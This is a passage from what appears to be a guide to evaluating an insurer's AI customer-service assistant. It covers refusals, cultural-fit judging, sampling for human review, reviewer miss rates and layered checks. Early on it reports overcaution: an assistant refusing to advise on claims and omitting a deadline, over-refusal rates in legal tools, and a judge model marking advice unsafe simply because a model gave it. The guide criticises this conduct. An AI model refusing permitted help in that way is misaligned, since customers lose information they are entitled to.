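A specific caveat is more useful than a general one. "Different rules apply if the policyholder has died" would stop the daughter from assuming that the 14-day rule is the only one. The insurer can test any disclaimer by showing one group of readers the reply with the disclaimer and another group the reply without it, then asking both what they would do about the claim. If readers in both groups are equally likely to give up the claim, the disclaimer isn't protecting them.

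Refusing, the other tempting solution, omits the deadline just as the original reply did. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't advise on individual claims" therefore fails the first row of the table, and if the insurer has a duty to advise, it could itself be a breach. Some judges would still reward it, since it contains no promise or misstatement. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this preference when it marked advice as unsafe simply because a model had given it.

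Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining answers safer. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI refused, missed the point or cited nothing for 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Yet it gave incorrect or misgrounded answers about as often as Lexis+ AI did, and it answered only 19% of questions accurately, compared with 65%. These results partly reflect its smaller collection of documents, not just caution.

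The insurer therefore needs test messages of both kinds. It could write 40 pairs of similarly worded questions, each with one about its own policies that the assistant must answer and one about inheritance, tax or disputes that the assistant must hand over. Suppose the assistant hands over 39 of the 40 questions it should, but also 22 of the policy questions. A test without the policy questions would show a 97.5% success rate, even though more than half the customers with a simple question about their own policy would get no answer.

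## Checking cultural fit

Legal checks work because a lawyer can write the rules down before anyone grades a reply. Cultural norms are harder to write down, because the people who follow them may never have put them into words, even though they notice when somebody breaks one.

### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors from Google, South Korea's KAIST and Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada, gives two examples of such errors. In a story set in Bangladesh, a model put a character in a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. In a story set in Indonesia, it used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate the scent with funerals. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either detail, because Bangladesh has coffee shops and jasmine does smell nice.

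Thick errors are mistakes of connotation, setting, specificity or missing context that a native reader notices even though no single fact is wrong. A thin error, such as the wrong date for a festival, can be checked in a reference book. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made them widely known. A thin description covers only the action, while a thick one includes its meaning for the people involved. For example, "he closed one eye" is thin, and "he winked to show his friend that he was joking" is thick. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to how AI systems represent cultures, and *JuICE* turned their proposal into categories of error.

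The researchers first tried two existing methods. One extracted every cultural claim from a response and searched for support on Wikipedia or Google. Its F1 against native readers' marks was only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. Wikipedia supported too few claims, and Google supported about four in five. In 2,122 sentences, Google supported a claim even though readers had marked the passage as wrong. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but used it to mean mourning for the dead, when the feeling is much broader and more historical.

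The other method checked whether a response agreed with a documented norm. One norm was that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. A response about Korean desserts passed because it mentioned black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, but Korean readers knew of no such desserts. Responses that passed still averaged about 6.1 errors, compared with 8.6 for those that failed.

### What readers found and judges missed

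For the main study, three models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They wrote in English and, for the last three countries, also in the main local language. This produced 1,050 prompt-response pairs. Another model corrected the grammar so that surface mistakes wouldn't dominate.

Forty-four native speakers then looked for errors. Two of them independently read each response, highlighted any passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why in their own words. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro annotated the same responses. In a second round, the readers checked each other's marks and the models', and the researchers kept an error only if every reader who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, which a model sorted into categories.

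Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.1 and 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. These shares are approximate because the model that sorted the errors into categories agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.56. Despite its lower share, Gemini may have found more thick errors than people did, since in the first round it marked 4.9 errors per response, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.1 and about 2.3 for people. Depending on the model, country and language, readers accepted 84–93% of the models' marks but only 64–87% of each other's. Either people overlook many errors that they recognise once someone points them out, or fluent explanations persuade them to accept the models' marks.

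The researchers then tested ten models as judges. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the validated errors, and 46% of the errors it marked matched a validated one. The 46% is probably too low, because nobody checked the rest, and some may be real errors that the first round missed. Two models had helped to build the full set of validated errors, so the errors that people had found are a fairer test. No judge found more than 48% of those.

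The table gives an example of five categories and the share of errors that the six best judges found in each.

| Category | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake (thin) | Calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, which means soybeans | 36–72% |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Specificity (thick) | Treating Indonesian students' "religious activities" as the same thing as Islamic study | 28–47% |
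| Connotation (thick) | Using the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
| Missing context (thick) | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

Missing context was the hardest problem to detect, just like omissions in the clinical notes. People may also have under-reported it, because they could record an error only by highlighting a passage.

Judges could also look accurate while missing most errors. When it only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but caught just 24% of the faulty sentences.

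Explaining thick errors to a judge helped a little. With definitions and examples of every category, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of errors instead of 34%, but the share of its marks that were correct fell from 60% to 52%, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Its detection rate rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. With similar guidance, two Gemini models found 10 to 12 percentage points more of the thick cultural errors, though their F1 fell slightly. The choice of examples matters, because Gemma became worse at four of the five thick categories when it was shown only thin errors.

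### Judging against a stated norm

LLM judges did much better in two other studies. In *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues tested advice on everyday situations in 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. Two LLM judges graded the advice against a documented norm, in this case that hosts don't open presents straight away. The judges agreed with human annotators at kappas of 0.72 and 0.73, although the comparison covered only 105 annotations.

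In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) had GPT-5 grade models' explanations of cultural situations and compared its grades with those of three trained annotators on 400 responses. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on whether an answer was correct at a kappa of 0.79, close to the 0.82 among the annotators themselves. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81 on four more interpretive qualities, including whether the answer showed an understanding of a symbol's meaning.

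These results are compatible with the poor ones in *JuICE* because the judges had an easier task. They received a norm or other reference material and had to decide whether the answer matched it. Judges in *JuICE* had to notice that the jasmine was wrong, which meant recalling an association without a cue from the story. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between judging items and listing them. The models that Arif and colleagues asked for advice also showed this gap. When told only the country, they picked the better of two options 76–87% of the time but gave good advice in their own words only 58–75% of the time.

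A stated norm can also be wrong. When Arif and colleagues gave models a false norm, such as that Indonesian hosts open presents immediately, the share of good advice fell by 32 to 47 percentage points. In most cases, the right answer returned when the researchers blocked the false norm inside the model, so the model had the knowledge but didn't use it. These were fairly small models giving advice, but a judge may be even more likely to follow a false norm, since it is instructed to grade by it. Native readers should therefore check every norm before a judge receives it.

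Anyone checking cultural fit should also check the limits of a norm. Of the 78 responses on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed most in *CURE*, 38% depended on distinctions between subgroups and 32% on conflicts between norms. A norm is easier to apply correctly if it states whom it covers and which circumstances override it.

### Judges in other languages

A judge validated in English may be unreliable in the language of the reply. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges outside English-only settings. Eight included no check of the judge. Others checked it only where labels were easy to get. For example, one judge rated conversations in five languages, but its developers compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also cites a study by Fu and Liu in which judges scored the same content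 in 25 languages with poor consistency across languages; the average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two ratings) was about 0.3. In another study the review cites, judges agreed less with people when answers depended on local culture.

Translating the judge's instructions can help or hurt. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four judges in 27 languages, mostly on human-written texts. Switching the instructions from English to the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Part of Gemma's rise was probably a recovery from the unusually low scores it gave with the plain English prompt. The models are old, and higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but the opposite shifts are a good reason to try both versions of the instructions on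 labelled replies in each language.

Models have plenty of German training data, so the insurer's problem is milder than it would be in Yoruba. Even so, *JuICE*'s judges found thick errors more often in English responses than in Korean, Indonesian or Bengali ones about the same country, possibly because the errors themselves differed. Four models built for particular regions did no better than the best general ones.

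### Whose preferences a judge follows

Even in one language, a judge may agree with some readers much more than with others. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answer questions of taste about 626 images of food, clothing and buildings. One example is convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Annotators agreed within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The groups agreed on which culture each image came from, so their disagreement was about how good the things in it were.

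Six models rated the same images from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03 points on average and from the American annotators' by 1.37. This is weak evidence that models favor Chinese tastes, because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators usually gave the higher ratings on disputed images. Asking a model to answer as an American narrowed the gap but did not close it, and showing it example ratings widened the gap, even when those ratings were American. Models from American and Chinese developers differed by only about 0.1 points.

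The study used generated images and annotators who knew both cultures well, so its figures may not apply to customer service. But in text as well as images, a judge that rarely gives low scores will tend to agree most with the readers who are easiest to please. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. If the insurer's judge has a kappa of 0.7 with readers under 30 and 0.2 with readers over 60, an average would hide its failure to represent older customers.

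### Choosing readers and allowing a split verdict

Being a native speaker isn't enough to judge cultural fit. *JuICE* required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the country, but it recruited mainly through universities and an online platform. Among its annotators, 80% of the Koreans were under 25, 93% of the Bangladeshis were men, and nobody outside the United States was 45 or older. Students may not notice what would offend a pensioner. The insurer should look for reviewers who live in the country now and resemble its customers in age, region and dialect, and keep a record of who they were. They don't need to know about insurance, because their job is to notice how a reply comes across.

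The number of readers depends on how widely shared the faults are. If 30% of customers would object to a phrase, two randomly chosen readers will both miss it 49% of the time, five will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten will all miss it 3% of the time. If a team counts only faults that both of two readers mark independently, it will catch this one just 9% of the time. *JuICE* used a milder form of this rule, since the second reader saw the first one's mark, but its agreed errors probably still leave out many that bother only a minority. Five readers per locale is a reasonable start for finding faults. Estimating how many customers would mind takes far more. If three out of ten readers object, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. (The next section deals with the cost of reviewers' time.)

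When readers disagree, the team should first rule out misunderstandings, as with any criterion. If they still disagree, especially along lines such as age or region, the team should report a split verdict with each side's reasons. Polling several models won't settle the disagreement, because models tend to make the same errors.

Suppose a customer who has lost a suitcase writes to the insurer using *du*, and the assistant answers with *du*. Six of ten readers approve, and the four who object are all over 50. A majority vote would label the reply sound and teach the judge to ignore the older readers. The insurer would do better to record the split and choose a policy. It might choose *Sie* because sounding a bit stiff to customers who wanted *du* is better than risking disrespect to those who expected *Sie*.

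### Tailoring without stereotyping

Adapting replies to a culture can easily turn into stereotyping. *JuICE* marks it as an error when someone at a Seoul sports bar is holding a soda, because the custom during big football matches is beer with fried chicken. Koreans may well find the soda odd, but a judge that treated the custom as a rule would object to any Korean character who doesn't drink. *JuICE* also counts overgeneralisation as an error, as in the example about Islamic study, where the students are wrongly assumed to be Muslim.

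An assistant that doesn't tailor its advice to the user's culture is likely to treat everyone as if they lived in an English-speaking country. When Arif and colleagues didn't name a country, the models' advice matched local norms 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points.

More detailed norms for each religion or ethnic group are risky. In *CURE*, no model scored above 0.58 out of 1 for reflecting the norms of a subgroup in its explanations, and an insurer would have to guess which group a customer belonged to. Limiting norms to the company's own manners is safer, because a norm like "Address customers as *Sie*" requires no belief about the customer, unlike "offer a prayer to Muslim customers". What customers say about themselves should take priority over the norm for their country.

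The insurer can test for stereotyping by sending the same German message about a father's death under the names Anna Becker and Aylin Yılmaz. Both replies should use *Sie* and express sympathy in a similar way. If only the reply to Aylin Yılmaz contains a religious blessing, the assistant has guessed a customer's faith from her name.

### From marked passages to written norms

The insurer starts by choosing its locales, meaning combinations of language and country. Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland need separate readers even though they share a written language. The insurer should also check a norm from one language before applying it to another. Companies in Sweden call nearly everyone *du*, so a formal pronoun there could seem cold or odd.

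For each locale, readers get real replies in the original language and the customer messages that prompted them. They mark anything that feels wrong and explain why in their own words. They should also answer a separate question about what is missing. Other readers then check the marks. Adding a model's marks helps because models and readers find different errors. It is best to add them only after the readers have finished, since seeing them earlier could influence what readers notice.

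In the refund reply, German readers would probably mark "Hi Anna" and every *du*. They might also mark *Schick uns einfach die Policennummer* ("Just send us the policy number"), where the verb form alone treats her as a friend. If similar marks recur in other replies, the insurer can write down a norm:

> In Germany, address customers as *Sie* and use the matching verb forms, as in *Senden Sie uns*. Open with *Guten Tag*. Add *Frau* or *Herr* and a surname only if the customer has given them. If the customer reports a death, use *Sie* even if they wrote *du*.

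The last sentence needs its own check, because readers who accept *du* in a message about a suitcase may reject it after a death. Once the readers approve the norm, the insurer adds it to the judge's prompt and validates the judge on labelled German replies. The table compares the verdicts the insurer could expect on three phrases, including verdicts from a simple word search.

| Phrase in a reply | Search for *du*, *dir* and *dein* | Judge that has the norm | Native readers |
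|---|---|---|---|
| *Schick uns die Policennummer* ("Send us the policy number", as to a friend) | Passes | Fails | Object |
| *Ihr Vertrag "Dein Reiseschutz"* ("Your policy", for a product whose name means "Your travel cover") | Fails | Passes | Accept |
| *das Geld von Ihrem Papa* ("your dad's money", with the formal "your") | Passes | Passes | Object |

With the norm in its prompt, the judge can correctly assess the first two phrases, which the word search gets wrong. It passes the third because the pronoun is correct. But *Papa* is a word used within families, and a German reader would find it intrusive from a company, even after *Ihrem*. A developer who fixed the original reply by changing every *du* to *Sie* would miss this error. The insurer should therefore keep asking readers to mark new replies freely after the judge is in use. If readers object to *Papa* in several replies, the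 insurer can add a norm that the company writes *Vater*.

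## Planning human review

Besides native readers, an insurer needs people to write the criteria and decide what the assistant may promise. People also have to label the test sets that show whether a judge works, and settle the cases on which checks or reviewers disagree. They have to audit the checks too, by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate what the checks miss. If models did all of this, the team would learn only whether its models agree with one another.

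People can't read every reply, since grading even 10,000 takes hundreds of hours. The team has to decide how many to read and which ones, and it needs a way to tell how much the readers miss.

### How many outputs to read

The failure rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no failures. If 1% of all replies fail, the chance that 300 random replies contain no failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance is smaller. So after 300 clean reviews, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a sample with no failures, this upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of reviews, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews. One failure among 300 reviews raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

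The bound applies only to the traffic that was sampled. Suppose the insurer sells five products in ten languages and wants a separate bound for each of the four kinds of failure. That makes 200 groups, which need 60,000 reviews at 300 per group. If each review takes five minutes, including writing a reason for the verdict, the total is 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Even then, if every group had a true failure rate of 1%, about ten of the 200 samples would contain no failures by chance.

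One reader can check a reply for several kinds of failure at once, which saves time because the reader only has to understand the customer's situation once. The table compares three ways of dividing the work, using invented review times.

| Readers | Reviews | Minutes per review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reader for each kind of failure | 60,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| One reader for missing information, tone and cultural fit, plus a lawyer for legal risk | 30,000 | 8 for the reader, 5 for the lawyer | 3,250 |
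| One reader for all four kinds | 15,000 | 10 | 2,500 |

The last option looks cheapest, but it needs someone in each language who knows the insurer's policies and the local law and also resembles its customers, and few such people exist. The second option is more realistic, since a claims handler who grew up in the country can often judge everything except the law. Even a qualified reader may miss more of each kind of failure when looking for several at once, so the insurer should measure this before counting the hours as saved.

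Merging groups also saves time. Tone and cultural fit probably depend more on the language than on the product, so the insurer could pool the five products when checking for those two kinds of failure. That leaves 120 groups and 3,000 hours, even with a separate reader for each kind. But pooling can hide a bad group. If 4% of replies about one product fail and none of the others do, the pooled failure rate is 0.8%.

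### How many failures reviewers miss

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every failure they read, but physicians missed most of the errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

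In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. With only four faulty drafts, this is weak evidence that people find the two equally hard to catch. But the study is a clear warning that reviewers can be overconfident, since 90% of these physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

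If the insurer's reviewers caught only a third of failures, 300 reviews that found no failures would only show that the failure rate was below 3%, not 1%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 900 reviews per group, which would raise the total from 5,000 hours to 15,000. A one-third catch rate may be too pessimistic, because the physicians were answering messages, while the insurer's reviewers would have a rubric and no other task. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

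This tendency is known as the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it on a medical crowdsourcing platform where people looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled cases. They varied how common blasts were among the cases with known answers, which the platform used to give feedback. They also varied whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. They recommend adjusting the share of positive cases in the feedback, asking for probabilities, and correcting those probabilities with a simple formula before combining them. The insurer's problem may be worse, because a reviewer who sees one failure in 50 replies has much less reason to expect another than someone who sees one in five.

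Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes, may add to the problem. Biro and colleagues suspect that it affected their physicians, and that the many sound drafts made them less vigilant. But the simulation had no group that worked without AI drafts, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to automation rather than ordinary haste.

### Why qualified reviewers disagree

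Even careful experts often disagree. In the HealthBench data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether medical answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is therefore a little under 0.4, which is low for experts who had written criteria.

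Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%, and nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, but this is partly true by definition, because the same votes were used to classify answers as borderline.

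Missing information is the cause of disagreement that a team can do most about. When a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical ambiguity made no difference. The insurer's test cases should therefore state facts such as the date of death and the status of the claim, so that reviewers don't each fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Adding these facts won't remove most of the disagreement, because such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation.

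### When output grows faster than the reviewers

Software companies have already had to deal with AI that produces more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it takes effect. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

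| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. A company that tracked only the number of careful reviews would have seen an improvement.

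The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, chosen partly because it was unusually favourable to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a later study that includes interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes the same pressure and warns that it can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

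The finding about load probably applies to prose as well, because careful reading also takes time there and approval takes one click. The reassuring finding about quality doesn't apply to prose. Programs have automated tests, and a bad change often causes a visible fault that somebody then reverses. A reply that omits the bereavement exception causes no crash, and the insurer can't withdraw it once the daughter has acted on it. If its reviewers started to skim, the insurer might see no change in any of its figures.

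Studies of doctors' messages provide more direct evidence on prose. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. The AI drafted a response to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations and concluded that physicians may need more time to edit a draft than to write their own reply. A review plan should therefore include time to correct failures as well as find them.

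### Choosing which outputs to read

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but most of its replies will be sound. Risk-weighted sampling takes more replies from groups where failures are likely or would do serious harm. Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies answer a message about a death, and 10% of those fail, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. A random sample of 600 replies would contain about nine failures. If the insurer instead read 300 replies from each group, it would see about 33 failures.

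It can't report 33 out of 600, or 5.5%, as its failure rate. It has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

The 95% margin on this estimate is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the random sample. The insurer sees nearly four times as many failures with almost the same precision. It still shouldn't read only the messages about deaths, because 95 of the 145 failures are in the ordinary replies, and some of those may be of a kind nobody has thought of yet.

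The insurer should fix the groups and sample sizes before it starts. Some newer methods instead use a model to choose which outputs people label, adjusting the choice as labels come in. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops one such method and reports that, on a dataset of rare events, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. A simple plan with known sampling rates is safer when only a few outputs in a hundred fail.

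Like the people who write the criteria, reviewers also need to suit the kind of failure they check for. Untrained raters missed many replies that endorsed a user's suspicions, so that part of the tone check needs trained people. Cultural fit needs native readers. The team should record who reviewed each reply and for what, because a reply that a lawyer has approved may never have been checked for tone.

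### Reviewing twice and settling disagreements

In a blind double review, two people grade the same reply without seeing each other's verdict or the automated judge's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful version with three senior physicians, none of whom had helped write the rubrics. Each graded a model's answers to 159 questions, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing the others' verdicts or the automated judge's. The researchers measured each physician's performance against the verdicts of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. They then compared the automated judge with these results to see whether it performed about as well as a physician.

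Double review costs more than twice as much as single review. If the insurer's reviewers disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians, 1,000 replies would need 2,000 reviews and another 225 decisions by an adjudicator, a third person who settles disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict which replies people would disagree on, so it would be hard to save the second review for those. Their best model, which used features such as the length of the answer, had an AUC of 0.58. The insurer could instead double-review a random fifth of the sample, plus every reply where a mistake would be critical.

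The adjudicator should see both reviewers' reasons but not their names, and should write down the reason for the final verdict. Disagreements about what the insurer should want still go back to the rubric. When customers themselves disagree, as they do over *du* and *Sie*, the disagreement stays on record.

Adjudication doesn't help with failures that both reviewers miss, because the adjudicator never sees those replies. If each reviewer independently catches a third of failures, both will miss 44% of them. The overlap between the reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real failures and the second finds 24, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer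 also caught 40% of all failures, the total is 24 / 0.40 = 60. Together they found 42, so about 18 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones.

### Measuring and supporting attention

The insurer can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting known failures among the replies. It might take a sound reply and remove the deadline, or add an unauthorised promise. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted failures, or 60%, and finds 6 real ones among 1,000 ordinary replies. The real number is probably closer to 10. With only 40 plants, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 45% to 74%, so a team needs to collect results over several weeks before judging any one reviewer.

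As in a judge's test set, planted failures that are easier to catch than natural ones will make reviewers look better than they are. The insurer also has to keep the plants out of its failure counts and away from customers. Reviewers should know that the queue contains plants, but not which replies they are. A reviewer who is afraid of missing a plant may flag everything, so the insurer should also track how often reviewers flag sound replies.

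Planted failures raise the failure rate in the review queue, and prompt feedback on them may counter the prevalence effect. Mixing flagged and unflagged replies in one queue also raises the rate. In the first section's example, the judge flagged 135 of 1,000 replies, and 40 of those had failed. If reviewers read those 135 together with 135 random replies that the judge passed, about 15% of their queue will be failures, compared with 5% of ordinary traffic. The reviewers don't know which replies the judge flagged, so its verdict can't influence theirs. The insurer could also follow Epping and Caplin and ask reviewers for a probability of failure. A reviewer who vaguely suspects a missing exception can then enter 30%, and the insurer can send the reply to a second reader.

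A model can help reviewers by pointing to evidence without giving a verdict. For the refund reply, it could display the bereavement clause next to the customer's message and leave the reviewer to notice that the reply never mentions the clause. A label such as "complete, 92% confidence" would encourage the reviewer to agree. The models' marks may have had a similar effect on readers in *JuICE*. If the insurer shows reviewers the judge's verdict, the reviewers should record their own first.

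Even evidence can narrow a reviewer's attention, since someone who receives three clauses may check only those three. To test for this, the insurer can give the clauses to half of its reviewers and plant the same failures for everyone, some that depend on the selected clauses and some that depend on a clause the model didn't select. Providing the clauses is worthwhile if it raises detection of the first type without lowering detection of the second.

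### Combining judge scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates a failure rate from a small number of human labels and a large number of judge scores. It uses the labels to correct errors in the scores, which are not enough on their own. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, tested it on several real tasks, and in every one, confidence intervals that treated a model's predictions as the truth missed the true value.

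Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge scores both the sample and all the rest. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be written as:

failure rate = experts' failure rate in the sample − λ × (judge's flag rate in the sample − judge's flag rate in the rest)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the judge's flags count. At 0, the formula ignores the judge. To see how it works with a weight of 1, suppose experts label 400 of 10,000 replies and fail 48 of them, or 12%. The judge flags 46 of the same 400, or 11.5%, but only 9.8% of the other 9,600. The sample therefore seems to contain more failures than usual, and the formula adjusts for this:

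12% − 1 × (11.5% − 9.8%) = 10.3%

If the judge caught 39 of the 48 failures and raised 7 false alarms, the 95% margin on this estimate is about 2.0 percentage points. The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 12% with a margin of 3.2 points. Without the judge, the experts would have to label more than twice as many replies to reach the smaller margin.

Unlike the correction formula in the section on LLM judges, this one doesn't rely on error rates from an older test set. If the labelled sample is random and the team fixes λ in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased. A biased judge can still make the estimate less precise.

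With λ = 1 and plenty of unlabelled outputs, the method saves labels roughly when the judge and the experts disagree on fewer outputs than fail. In the example, they disagreed on 16 replies and 48 failed. If the team instead chooses λ to minimise the margin, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's flags and the experts' verdicts. A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of the labels, and 0.3 saves 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if the judge's flags carry no information, the team needs as many human labels as it would without the judge.

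The next table applies this to several judges. It gives the number of human labels needed with each judge to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. The last row uses the error rates of the four-step check for missing facts in clinical notes.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs that fail | Labels needed, λ = 1 | Labels needed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 420 | 380 |
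| 80% | 2% | 2% | 1,190 | 650 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 4,750 | 905 |
| 24.6% | 2.7% | 5% | 1,330 | 940 |

Like flag precision, the saving depends on the base rate, so a judge that works well at a 10% failure rate saves much less at 2%. With λ = 1, the judge from the earlier sections would make the estimate so imprecise that the team would need almost five times as many labels. The check for missing facts saves only about 6% even with the best λ. So current checks hardly reduce the number of replies people have to read for omissions, where human review is most needed.

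When failures are rare, the labelled sample may contain only two or three, too few to estimate the margin or choose λ reliably. If it contains none, the rule of three is a better guide. The method also treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If they catch only half of the failures, the estimate will be about half the true rate, however many judge scores the team adds. The team can plant failures to measure what share the experts catch.

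## Combining the checks and deciding what to escalate

People can read only a small share of an assistant's replies, so a team has to decide which ones. Teams usually arrange the checks in layers. Cheap checks run on every reply and send the ones they can't settle to slower or more expert checks, which is called escalation. Layers can save a lot of money, but they protect customers only if the later checks catch what the earlier ones miss.

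### Six layers

Fixed rules run first because they are code and take almost no compute. They check, for example, that the reply is in German and contains any sentence the lawyers require.

Next, narrow classifiers each answer one fixed question, such as whether the customer reports a death, and the answer determines which criteria apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two models that could do this job, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On benchmarks with human labels, each was significantly less accurate than inexpensive LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. With 2,000 tokens of context per reply, running Jev on 100,000 replies would cost about $8, compared with about $500 for GPT-5.4.

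A structured judge then applies the rubric one criterion at a time, with the policy terms and the customer's message in its prompt. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared such a judge with human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases. Both answered three yes-or-no questions, including whether the summary recorded what the support agent had promised. The judge matched an expert auditor better than the annotators did on nearly every measure and was about 15 times faster.

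Doubtful cases go to a stronger judge. It needs new information as well as more computing power, because a larger model with the same incomplete prompt will probably make the same mistake. A specialist reviewer handles the cases the stronger judge can't decide, and one named owner can change the assistant or withdraw the feature. The costs below are rough estimates for the insurer.

| Layer | What it receives | Cost | What it passes on |
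|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The reply and simple facts, such as the customer's language | Almost nothing | Every reply, with broken rules marked |
| Narrow classifiers | Also the customer's message | $0.0001 per reply | Labels that select the criteria |
| Structured judge | Also the rubric, the relevant policy terms and the local norms | $0.005 per reply | Failed critical criteria and uncertain verdicts |
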